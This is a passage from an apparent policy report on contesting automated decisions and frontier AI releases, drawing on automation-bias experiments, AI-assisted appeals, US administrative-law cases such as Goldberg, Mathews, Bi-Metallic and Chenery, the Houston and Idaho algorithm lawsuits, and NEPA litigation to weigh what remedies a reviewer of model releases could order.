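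The survey describes the evidence as of about five years ago, and even then not all of it was negative. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. More recent experiments show more clearly when people notice a mistake.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a study of 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI advice. Others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants who got the generic model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

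The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic model they favoured men. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and they would have earned more by always following the advice. When the EU Policy Lab (2025) published the findings, it said that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fieldwork dates from 2023, but the models were simple statistical ones that many lenders could still use.

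In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, participants followed AI recommendations much more often. They picked three of five candidates for interview, and four of the five were qualified and had equal credentials. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes four rounds, in which participants had no advice, neutral advice, or moderately or severely biased advice from a simulated AI system. Without AI, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With race-biased advice, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The equal credentials may explain much of the difference between the two experiments, because a reviewer who sees no reason to prefer either candidate has no grounds for rejecting the recommendation.

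The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

Wrong suggestions from an automated system mislead experts as well as novices, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for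 a medical product, and rarer errors might be even harder to notice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study could not prove this, and the cadets were volunteers who faced no real consequences.

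*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of an AI system's responses. The cardiologists usually identified the fabrications, and doctors working with the system made fewer errors overall. These doctors could compare the system's claims with a patient's test results and knew enough to recognise a false one.

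Study results vary too much to give a single estimate of how many errors human reviewers catch. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. An organisation therefore cannot assume that adding a reviewer makes its decisions more accurate, and has to measure the reviewer's effect on the particular task.

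### Appeals written with AI

AI may also change how many people appeal. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that the company Claimable uses a language model to write letters challenging refused health-insurance claims. Fewer than 1 per cent of patients appeal against a refused claim, according to the article, so even a modest increase could correct many errors.

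The best figures on volume come from Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal that hears disputes between workers and employers. Most of its cases concern dismissals by human managers, but the people who bring them face the same obstacles as people who challenge automated decisions. Dynamic Business reports that the Commission received slightly more than 30,000 cases a year until about 2023 and 44,075 in 2024–25, and that it projected between 50,000 and 55,000 for 2025–26. It received 44,039 in the first ten months of 2025–26, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase*.

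AI is probably one of several causes of the growth. In the Commission's survey, 40 per cent of applicants in dismissal cases said they had used AI, and tribunal members put the figure nearer 50 per cent (Shannon and Rothfield 2026, *Drowning in dismissal claims*). According to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims*, AI increases the workload by making claims easier to file, so fewer people give up beforehand. It also directs people who cannot claim unfair dismissal to another type of case and overstates their chances.

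Some of the extra cases therefore come from people with good claims who would once have stayed silent, and others from people with weak claims and too much confidence. The Commission has responded by managing the workload rather than discouraging AI altogether. A draft that the Fair Work Commission (2026) published in March would require people to disclose any use of AI and confirm that they had checked the document. The government has also introduced a bill that would let the Commission decide some cases without a hearing if both sides agree, and restrict people who repeatedly bring hopeless cases.

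More appeals can correct more errors even if each one gets less attention. In the example at the start of this section, suppose AI raises the share of wronged people who appeal from 10 to 40 per cent, while overworked reviewers recognise only 50 per cent of valid claims instead of 80 per cent. The agency then corrects 1,000 errors instead of 400. But another 1,000 wronged people appeal in vain, twice the number who used to appeal at all, and everyone waits longer.

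Organisations can use AI as well. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, Jennifer Oliva worries that insurers could search their records for expensive patients who are unlikely to appeal, and deny those patients' claims. This would lower *a* among the people who are wronged, while the overturn rate stayed the same or rose. An organisation might also let an AI system decide appeals. That would save time, but it would not catch mistakes in records that the system shares with the one that made the original decision.

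### Conditions for effective review

A reviewer needs information that does not come from the system under review. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment could read most images correctly when they had no misleading advice, so a hospital could ask its radiologists to record their own opinion before seeing the software's. In a dispute over a debt, the independent information might be a bank statement or a conversation with the person concerned.

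*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If a bank's staff see only the applications its model is uncertain about, they won't see the ones the model gets wrong with confidence.

Sarra's prediction about employees who have to explain every disagreement with a machine suggests that time and authority are hard to separate. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a system that recommends whether people should receive welfare benefits. Officially, a caseworker always makes the final decision, but a participant from a civil-society group suggested that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a report for quality-assurance staff whenever they depart from the recommendation. The agency could instead require equally short explanations for agreeing and disagreeing. *Data Governance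 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

Reviewers who have the authority to override an automated decision do not always use it well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to make worse hires. Reviewers can improve only if they find out which of their decisions were right. The professionals in Gaudeul's study complained that they had no such feedback, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

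The organisation needs feedback too. HHS OIG found that one contractor, naviHealth, had processed half of the requests for nursing care, and that insurers overturned 97 per cent of its denials that patients appealed. No single patient could have seen that pattern. HHS OIG recommended that the government regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, so that officials could find such problems without waiting for complaints.

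Even complete appeal records omit the people who never appealed. The agency in the opening example could estimate its error rate by having independent reviewers examine, say, 500 randomly chosen decisions each year. At an error rate of 5 per cent, they would expect to find about 25 mistakes, enough to show that the 400 successful appeals corrected only a small share of the errors. This method works even when nobody has been refused anything, so an outside body could also use it to check a frontier developer's safety tests before a release.

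## Administrative law on individual decisions and general policies

People leave many wrong decisions unchallenged because they do not know what they would have to disprove. A court can often make a government agency disclose this. Long before agencies used AI, American courts required them to let people be heard before taking something from them. But courts treat a decision about one person very differently from a policy that applies to everyone, and most of a frontier developer's choices look more like policies.

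### The right to a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare. New York City had stopped paying John Kelly and others without first holding a full hearing. Recipients could object in writing beforehand, but the hearing came later. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because people who depend on welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait. Bellovin's *Contestability* explains that the Court also thought written objections unsuitable for people with little education and no money for a lawyer. Recipients had to be able to see the evidence, speak for themselves and question the city's witnesses.

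*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited this right. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports and a questionnaire. The Court held that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough. It reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, that medical reports raise fewer questions about who is telling the truth, and that a person who wins later receives the missed payments.

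Courts still use the three factors in that judgment to decide how much procedure someone is due. They consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Roughly, a safeguard is due if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of a wrong decision, *L* is the harm that a wrong decision does, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard per case.

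Suppose software cuts disabled people's care budgets by $3,000 and is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. A caseworker's check would cost $200 and catch half the errors. It would prevent an average of 0.05 × $3,000 = $150 in wrongful cuts per case, so the agency could refuse to provide it. But if a wrong cut can force someone into an institution, and a court counts each wrong cut as a $20,000 loss, the check is worth $1,000 per case. Judges do not do this arithmetic, and the result depends heavily on the value they put on the harm. The formula also undervalues some checks on software. A coding error affects every similar case, so a check that exposes it can help thousands of people besides the one who requested it.

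### Code as policy

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that automation had undermined the separation between two procedures on which these cases relied. Agencies gave individuals notice and a hearing, and they set general policy through public rulemaking. An automated system's code both contains a policy and applies it to each person, often without the safeguards of either procedure.

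Programmers can also change a policy by accident. Citron describes how they put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Someone who lost benefits could dispute the decision at a hearing but would have struggled to find the faulty rule behind it. Citron therefore wanted agencies to test their systems and investigate errors themselves, rather than rely on opposing sides at a hearing to expose them. She also wanted audit trails and more openness about the rules in the code. Ryan Calo and Citron went further in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), arguing that agencies should adopt new tools only when the tools strengthen the basis of the agencies' legitimacy.

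### Houston's teachers

In 2011 Houston's school district began rating teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which estimates how much a teacher has improved students' test results. A private company, SAS, compared the progress of each teacher's students with the state average. It then calculated

index = score ÷ standard error

where the standard error measures the statistical uncertainty of the score. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher with a score of −3 and a standard error of 1.4 had an index of −2.14 and fell into that category. With a standard error of 1.6, the index would have been −1.88, one category higher.

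The district defined ineffective teachers by these scores and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of them. It fell far short of this goal, though between 20 and 25 per cent of them left in each of the first three years. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*).

SAS treated its software as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with much more access than a teacher would get. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because SAS would have to rerun the whole analysis, which would cost money and might change every other teacher's result.

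The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals because the laboratory's samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The Houston judge found that the teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check their scores, and he let their procedural claim continue. He wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of basing such important decisions on secret algorithms, and he did not propose making SAS reveal its software.

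The teachers also argued that the scores were so volatile and biased that using them was irrational. The judge rejected this claim because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools that may achieve only marginal results. A teacher could insist on a way to check that SAS had calculated her score correctly, but she could not make the district choose a better measure of teaching.

The case settled in October 2017, before trial. The district, which had already ended its contract with SAS, agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using unverifiable scores as grounds for dismissal. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended value-added dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

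### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live in their own homes or in the community instead of an institution. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, and software turns the answers into a budget. It starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For a woman known as K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments.

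In 2011 the state sent notices that reduced people's budgets without explaining why. Some of them sued, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A federal court blocked the cuts and later made the case a class action covering the programme's roughly 3,600 participants as well as applicants.

The lawsuit revealed how the state had built the software. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), analysts started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 because so many contained errors or gaps. One record listed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the software set budgets too low for 10 to 15 per cent of participants, but nobody had checked. The state had once offered reconsideration by a person, which raised the budget in 62 per cent of cases. Like other figures from appeals, that is not an error rate for all budgets, but it made the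 state's decision to abolish reconsideration hard to defend.

The remaining option was to appeal to one of two managers, who could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety". No rule defined the phrase, and people who lost this first review did not learn why. An appeal could take many hours, but nearly 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them, and the state did not specifically pay anyone to help. A few points on the assessor's scoring booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but participants could not use the booklet as evidence at a hearing because its publisher held the copyright.

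The court applied the *Mathews* factors to these procedures. The booklet greatly affected the budget, and an assessor could easily misjudge someone or copy a score wrongly. The publisher might lose money if people copied the booklet, but a court order could limit who saw it. The risk of wrongly cutting someone's care therefore outweighed the publisher's possible loss. The court also thought clear standards would save money by shortening hearings. It told the state to define "health and safety", explain its refusals, make the relevant parts of the booklet available and ensure that every participant who appealed had a competent helper.

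The court then went further than the Houston judge. It held that the software was so unreliable that its use arbitrarily deprived people of property, and told the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve and test it. The evidence may partly explain the different results. The Idaho plaintiffs could cite the state's own estimates of how often the software failed, while the teachers' expert had conceded that the scores were correlated with at least one definition of effective teaching.

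The parties then settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. Idaho promised to replace the software and aimed to finish within two years. It chose a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, but the assessment's creator refused to let participants see the user's manual. In August 2023 the court ruled that withholding the manual would be unconstitutional, and it confirmed the ruling in March 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The creator then stopped working with the state. The ACLU of Idaho said in 2023 that about twenty other states were using the same assessment, though the ruling does not bind them.

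By then the state had also missed a June 2022 court deadline. In March 2025 the judge held the department in contempt, although he called it a close question and acknowledged the department's serious efforts. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote in his *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements of this kind. In January 2026 the department was "back to square one" and still looking for a new way to set budgets, according to *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), published by the Idaho Legislature. That spring lawmakers cut $21.8 million from payments to care providers. Some said the money had been meant for expanded services and the budget tool that never arrived, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026).

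The participants still gained a great deal. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that while they wait for the new system, their budgets remain at the highest level they have received since July 2011, and the state pays for help with appeals. The court stopped the cuts quickly, but after nine years its supervision had not produced a replacement system. Pi and colleagues advise people who challenge AI systems to treat implementing a promised change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.

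### Two tax cases from Denver

K.C. could have disputed her budget in two ways. If the assessor had entered the wrong age, she could have shown the error with a birth certificate. She could also have argued that $3,190.68 was too much to subtract from the budget of anyone her age, a complaint many other participants had. The Supreme Court had distinguished between these two kinds of dispute a century earlier, in two cases about taxes in Denver.

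In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the owners of the land beside it. The owners could complain in writing, but the council fixed each share without hearing them. The Court ruled that they were entitled to present arguments and, if necessary, evidence, however informally.

*Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) concerned an order that raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. A company that owned property there complained that it had not had a hearing, but the Court ruled that it was not entitled to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

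The argument in *Bi-Metallic* depends on several premises, and they do not all hold for the release of an AI model.

| Premise | Denver's property owners | People affected by a model release |
|---|---|---|
| There are too many people to hear each one | A whole city's property owners | Potentially millions of users and others |
| The decision does not depend on facts about any one of them | The order applied the same increase to all property | The developer relies mainly on test results and safeguards |
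| They have some power over the people who make the decision | They could vote for state officials or legislators | They cannot vote for the developer's managers |
| Therefore they are not entitled to individual hearings | The Court's conclusion | Hearings are still impractical, but the political protection is missing |

Too many people could be affected by a release to give each of them a hearing. If a million people each had five minutes to speak, a panel that sat for eight hours every day would need more than 28 years. Most would have little to add about the developer's tests, but a few might know something important. For example, a hospital might know that its old software has a flaw that the model could exploit. Its evidence would deserve attention even if it had no right to a hearing.

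Holmes's argument in *Bi-Metallic* relies on the premise that people's rights are protected by their power, "immediate or remote", over those who make the rule. That premise was already optimistic in 1915, since the order came from state bodies and people in Denver were only a minority of Colorado's voters. People have even less power over a frontier developer's managers. Voters can ask a legislature to regulate the company, but people in other countries cannot do even that. *Bi-Metallic* is therefore a good reason not to hold millions of hearings, but it does not justify leaving the public with no way to challenge a release, because the Court assumed that politics would provide one.

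The distinction can also favour the developer. If an agency blocked a release because of one company's test results, the company would have a strong claim to a hearing, because the decision would single it out on individual grounds, as Denver's did the owners in *Londoner*. If the agency allowed the release, the millions of people it might harm would normally have no such claim.

### What replaces the hearing

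In the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, Congress set a different procedure, called notice and comment, for most rules that apply generally. A federal agency has to publish its proposal, invite written comments and explain the rule it adopts. Anyone may comment, including people who could not show that the rule would harm them.

The agency does not have to follow the majority of comments, but courts require it to answer the significant ones. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), the government wanted to enforce a rule that smoked fish be heated enough to prevent botulism. Producers had warned that the heating would make smoked whitefish unsaleable, and the agency had never properly answered. An appeals court refused to enforce the rule against the company. A comment that only called the rule unfair would probably not have had this effect, because it would have given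 the agency nothing specific to answer.

People harmed by a final rule can usually ask a court to review it. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to reject agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard to define a wrong decision by an automated system.

The leading case on arbitrariness is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The responsible agency dropped the requirement in 1981 because most manufacturers planned to install belts that people could easily detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary because, even if the belts were useless, the agency had not explained why it did not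 require airbags. Under the ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. Its decision is arbitrary if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

The Court did not decide whether cars should have airbags, and that restraint makes this kind of review a useful example for AI model releases. Without choosing the launch date, a reviewer could ask whether the developer had considered an obvious alternative, such as restricted access, and whether its test results supported its explanation. The reviewer's powers if either answer is no are a separate question.

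Some courts have also treated an agency's new algorithm as a general rule. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), as Bellovin recounts, the state's supreme court found that officials had adopted a new method of allocating home care without proper notice. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies notify the public before they decide to automate and consult people during development, so that someone can find a shared fault before it affects many people. In Idaho, such consultation might have let advocates ask in advance what the $3,190.68 figure was meant to represent.

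### Private companies

None of this binds an ordinary private company. The constitutional right to due process restrains government, and the Administrative Procedure Act applies to federal agencies. If a private school had used the same SAS scores, its teachers could not have made the constitutional argument that succeeded in Houston. Even in Houston, the teachers sued the school district, not SAS. A bank that refuses a loan does not have to hold a *Goldberg* hearing, and a frontier developer does not have to answer objections before it releases a model. If the developer invites comments, it can ignore them unless it has made a binding promise not to.

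A statute can change this by giving people a right against the company, as European data-protection law does, or by making the company obtain approval from an agency that the public can challenge. A contract can also create duties, but usually only its parties can enforce them. Landau and colleagues want governments to use their buying power to require contractors to make their systems contestable and to stop contractors from using trade secrets to frustrate a challenge. Governments should settle such conditions before they sign a contract, as the two algorithm cases show. Houston depended on a supplier that would not let anyone check its work, and Idaho had already chosen an assessment when it discovered that the creator would not share the manual.

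This would help people affected by a government's use of a model, but not people who object to the model's release. A developer could also refuse the contract and sell to other customers.

### A right for groups

Kaminski and Malgieri propose treating affected groups as rights holders and recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. This would differ from a class action like *K.W.*, which combines the claims of individuals who each say the state has wronged them. A group right could exist before the system had harmed any identifiable member, or when each person's loss was too small to justify a lawsuit. Keller notes that small losses spread across many people are currently hard to litigate.

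Others focus more on the public as a whole. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people need ways to collectively contest decisions that do not follow the public interest. They see this as a guard against mistaken and arbitrary decisions and a necessary addition to democratic participation in AI governance. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) goes further and calls for people to help shape AI systems' objectives and data. It argues that rights to an explanation or to contest an output are mostly individual entitlements to clarify or correct something. But a right to shape a system's objectives is closer to a share in running the system than to a right to challenge the people who run it.

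A group right needs a group with identifiable members and someone to speak for it. Houston's teachers had a union, and Idaho's participants were on a list. The people a new model might affect have neither, and they disagree with one another. A programmer may want the model immediately, while an illustrator may want the company to withdraw it. A law could avoid this problem by letting any qualified organisation raise a specified failure, such as a missing test, without claiming to speak for everyone affected.

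Groups also need money and expertise. By 2016 the court in *K.W.* had awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees for four years of work, a crucial part of which was understanding the software. Kaminski's *Voices In, Voices Out* reviews several laws and voluntary frameworks that involve affected people in AI governance, and concludes that none adequately addresses how to give them the transparency and expertise they need. A right to contest a model's release would be of little use to a group that could not read the evaluations or pay somebody who could.

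### What procedural challenges cost

American environmental law provides some of the best evidence of what happens when outsiders can challenge general decisions. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but does not require them to choose the least harmful option. Opponents can sue if they think a study is inadequate, and courts then review it for arbitrariness.

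*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (Chiappa, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2024) examined 387 cases that federal appeal courts decided between 2013 and 2022. The agencies won about 80 per cent of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of an environmental study or permit and the end of the case. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports faster permitting, published the analysis. The 4.2-year figure does not measure the delay to the average project, because most projects never reach an appeal court and some can proceed during a lawsuit. But it also omits the extra time agencies spend on their studies in the hope of withstanding a lawsuit.

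The rate of such lawsuits depends on which decisions are counted. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimated that opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court, but most of those decisions were about minor matters that few people would oppose. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) looked only at projects that had needed the most detailed type of environmental review, and found lawsuits against nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. A major model release would attract more attention than a minor NEPA decision, so the second paper is probably the better guide.

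The law professor Nicholas Bagley made a broader case against such procedures in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He doubts that more procedure makes agencies more legitimate or protects them from capture by industry, as lawyers tend to assume. People also judge a government by whether it acts competently and promptly, and a rule that takes ten years to finish may earn it little respect. Procedures can even help industry, because large companies can afford to comment on every proposal and sue over the result. On this argument, a right to challenge AI policy could help frontier developers delay safety rules more often than it helps the public delay dangerous models.

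The Supreme Court narrowed environmental review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found that the study did not adequately cover the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts should defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their studies, and that the board did not have to assess separate projects. Three justices agreed only with the result, reasoning that the board had no power to reject the railway because of what others might do with the oil.

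Defenders of environmental review reply that lawsuits are not the main cause of delay. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022), in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions by the US Forest Service. They attribute many delays to staff shortages, unstable budgets and waiting for information from applicants, which limiting lawsuits would not solve. Defenders can also argue that agencies win most cases because the threat of a lawsuit makes them careful. The 80 per cent figure cannot settle this, because agencies would also win most cases if most of the lawsuits were weak. In 2023 Congress compromised by setting page limits and a general deadline of two years for the most detailed studies, while keeping judicial review.

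The defenders have a good case for keeping review, but its slowness would be a serious problem for AI. A railway may operate for 50 years, so a judgment that arrives after four years can still matter. The Midas Project shifted its complaints about OpenAI to newer models within about seven months. A court that took 4.2 years to review a release would probably be ruling on a model that few people still used. Challenges to a particular release would therefore need a decision within weeks. A slower procedure could work for policies that outlast any one model, such as the risk threshold at which a developer promises to stop.

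## What a reviewer may order and when review becomes direction

A reviewer who settles a dispute over a release within weeks still needs the power to act on that decision. If the reviewer can only ask for reasons, the developer can reply and carry on as before. But a reviewer who can write the release plan takes the decision away from the developer and becomes a new authority for the public to worry about.

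### Seven possible orders

Suppose a frontier developer has promised to test the final version of every model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but releases one after testing only an earlier version. A watchdog with standing, meaning the right to bring a challenge, complains to a reviewer. The developer could test the final version and release it again, offer it only to vetted customers, or abandon it. The table lists what the reviewer might order, roughly from weakest to strongest.

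| Remedy | Order about the release | Who chooses what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Demand reasons | Explain why the earlier tests were good enough | The developer |
| Require reconsideration | Decide again, taking the missing tests into account | The developer, which may confirm its decision |
| Suspend | Withdraw the model for 30 days during the review | The reviewer for 30 days, then the developer |
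| Set aside (cancel) | End the release because nobody tested the final version | The developer, which may not repeat the release without fixing the defect |
| Remit with instructions (send back) | Test the final version with its safeguards off, then decide again | The developer chooses the outcome, and the reviewer part of the procedure |
| Substitute | Offer the model only to vetted customers | The reviewer |
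| Supervise over time | Report every quarter for five years and get approval for changes to testing | Both, with the reviewer's share growing if new orders follow |

The first two orders leave the model on the market. American courts sometimes similarly send a flawed regulation back to the agency without cancelling it. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), an appeals court said the choice depends on how serious the flaw is and how much disruption cancelling would cause. By that standard, a reviewer might leave a model available while the developer publishes a missing document, but not while the developer runs a missing test of whether the model can help with biological weapons.

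The ranking is approximate. A developer might fix the defect behind a cancelled release in a week, while a six-month suspension could last most of a model's commercial life. A suspension therefore needs an end date, because otherwise the reviewer could decide the dispute by never finishing the review.

### Why cancelling a choice need not be direction

People who want outsiders to have some power over developers, but do not want anyone to run them, can argue as follows:

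1. A body directs an organisation if it can determine which option the organisation takes.
2. A body that may only set aside a choice, for stated reasons, leaves the organisation to choose what to do instead.
3. Such a body therefore does not direct the organisation.

The developer needs the reviewer's stated reasons to know what it has to fix. A reviewer who could cancel releases without giving reasons could keep cancelling them until the developer guessed which plan the reviewer wanted.

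American courts work under a similar limit when they review government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation that needed the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission refused to let them profit from those shares as other shareholders could, because it thought established court rules on managers' duties forbade it. The Supreme Court disagreed. The commission's lawyers also defended the order on grounds drawn from the agency's experience, but the Court would judge the order only on the reasons the commission had given when issuing it. If the judges had supplied a better reason, they would have been making a decision that Congress had left to the commission.

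The case went back to the commission, which reached the same result for new reasons. The Court upheld that result in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, objecting that the Court was approving an order identical to one it had rejected four years earlier.

*Chenery* is good evidence for the second premise, because the commission kept its choice. It also shows what a challenger may gain by winning. The developer in the example could test the final version, find nothing alarming and release the same model again. The watchdog would still have obtained a test that the developer had promised but not run. It would have gained much less if the developer had only needed to write a more persuasive memo. A reviewer therefore has to check the evidence behind the new reasons, as courts do when they review an agency's decision for arbitrariness.

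Lawyers in Britain and Australia distinguish an appeal on the merits, in which the reviewer asks what the right decision is, from judicial review, in which a court asks whether the decision-maker acted lawfully. In *Chief Constable of the North Wales Police v Evans* (1982), a chief constable had pushed a trainee officer to resign because of rumours about his private life, without hearing his side. The House of Lords held this unlawful but did not order the force to take him back, because that would have come too close to making the chief constable's decision for him.

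The Australian tribunal in the robodebt cases had the wider power to replace the government's decision about a person's debt, but the scheme continued. Replacing one decision directs the result of that case but not necessarily the policy. A model release is a single decision that covers everybody, so a tribunal that could replace it on a merits appeal would be choosing the company's release policy for that model.

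The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more general defence of limited review. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Elections alone do not prevent this, since a majority can ignore everyone else. In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), Pettit therefore gives people two roles. As voters they indirectly author public decisions, and as challengers they edit them. An editor can object to a draft and have it reconsidered but does not write it. Each challenger gets a hearing before an impartial body but not a veto, because individual vetoes would make government impossible.

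The comparison only partly fits the disputed release. Pettit wants people to be authors as well as editors, but nobody outside a frontier developer elects its managers. Editing can stop those managers from releasing a model for no good reason, but it can't give them a public mandate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues similarly that court-like procedures can justify how a platform moderates speech, but not how much power it has over speech. Editing also becomes direction when an editor rejects every draft but one, because the editor has then in effect chosen the text.

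### When only one option is left

Suppose the developer has *n* workable options and the reviewer's reason rules out *k* of them. The developer still has a choice if *n* − *k* is at least 2. One reason can rule out many options, so counting the reviewer's orders is not enough to tell whether a choice remains. For example, an objection to missing tests rules out only untested releases, while an objection that the model is too capable for anyone to use safely leaves the developer no option except abandoning it.

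When the choice is only whether to release a model, a reviewer who cancels the release can seem to have made that choice for the developer. The obvious safeguard is to let the developer make the same decision again after fixing the defect, as the commission did in *Chenery*. This is enough when the defect is a missing test, but not when nothing the developer could do would meet the objection. In that case the reviewer has determined what happens to the model, even though a reviewer who can only cancel releases can never force a company to release one. The power to block a model in this way may be worth having for the most dangerous models, but its supporters cannot defend it by claiming that the developer still chooses.

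A reviewer might also get to a preferred result in stages, by objecting first to the tests, then to the safeguards and then to the choice of customers. To prevent this, a law could require the reviewer to raise every known objection the first time. Under a similar rule, when the US Food and Drug Administration declines to approve a new drug, its letter to the company generally has to describe all the specific deficiencies it has identified. The law would need an exception for new evidence, but a determined reviewer could abuse it, so the developer also needs a way to appeal to a court. The rule and the appeal together are probably enough to protect the developer's choice, but they do not protect its schedule.

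Approval with conditions more easily becomes direction. A reviewer who lets a release stand only if the developer changes the training data, adds a particular filter and excludes certain customers has designed much of the product. Reviewers can avoid this by tying each condition to the defect and specifying a result instead of a method. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce crowding in its prisons to 137.5 per cent of their design capacity, because crowding was the main cause of unconstitutionally poor medical care. The state could comply by building prisons, moving prisoners elsewhere or releasing some of them. It chose to keep many people convicted of less serious crimes in county jails.

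California still chose how to meet the target, although the target greatly limited its options. Whether the same approach is enough for a release depends on how strict the target is. If only one known filter can reduce harmful answers to the required level, an order to reach that level is in effect an order to use that filter. The developer should at least be able to propose another way to fix the defect, and the reviewer should have to respond to the proposal.

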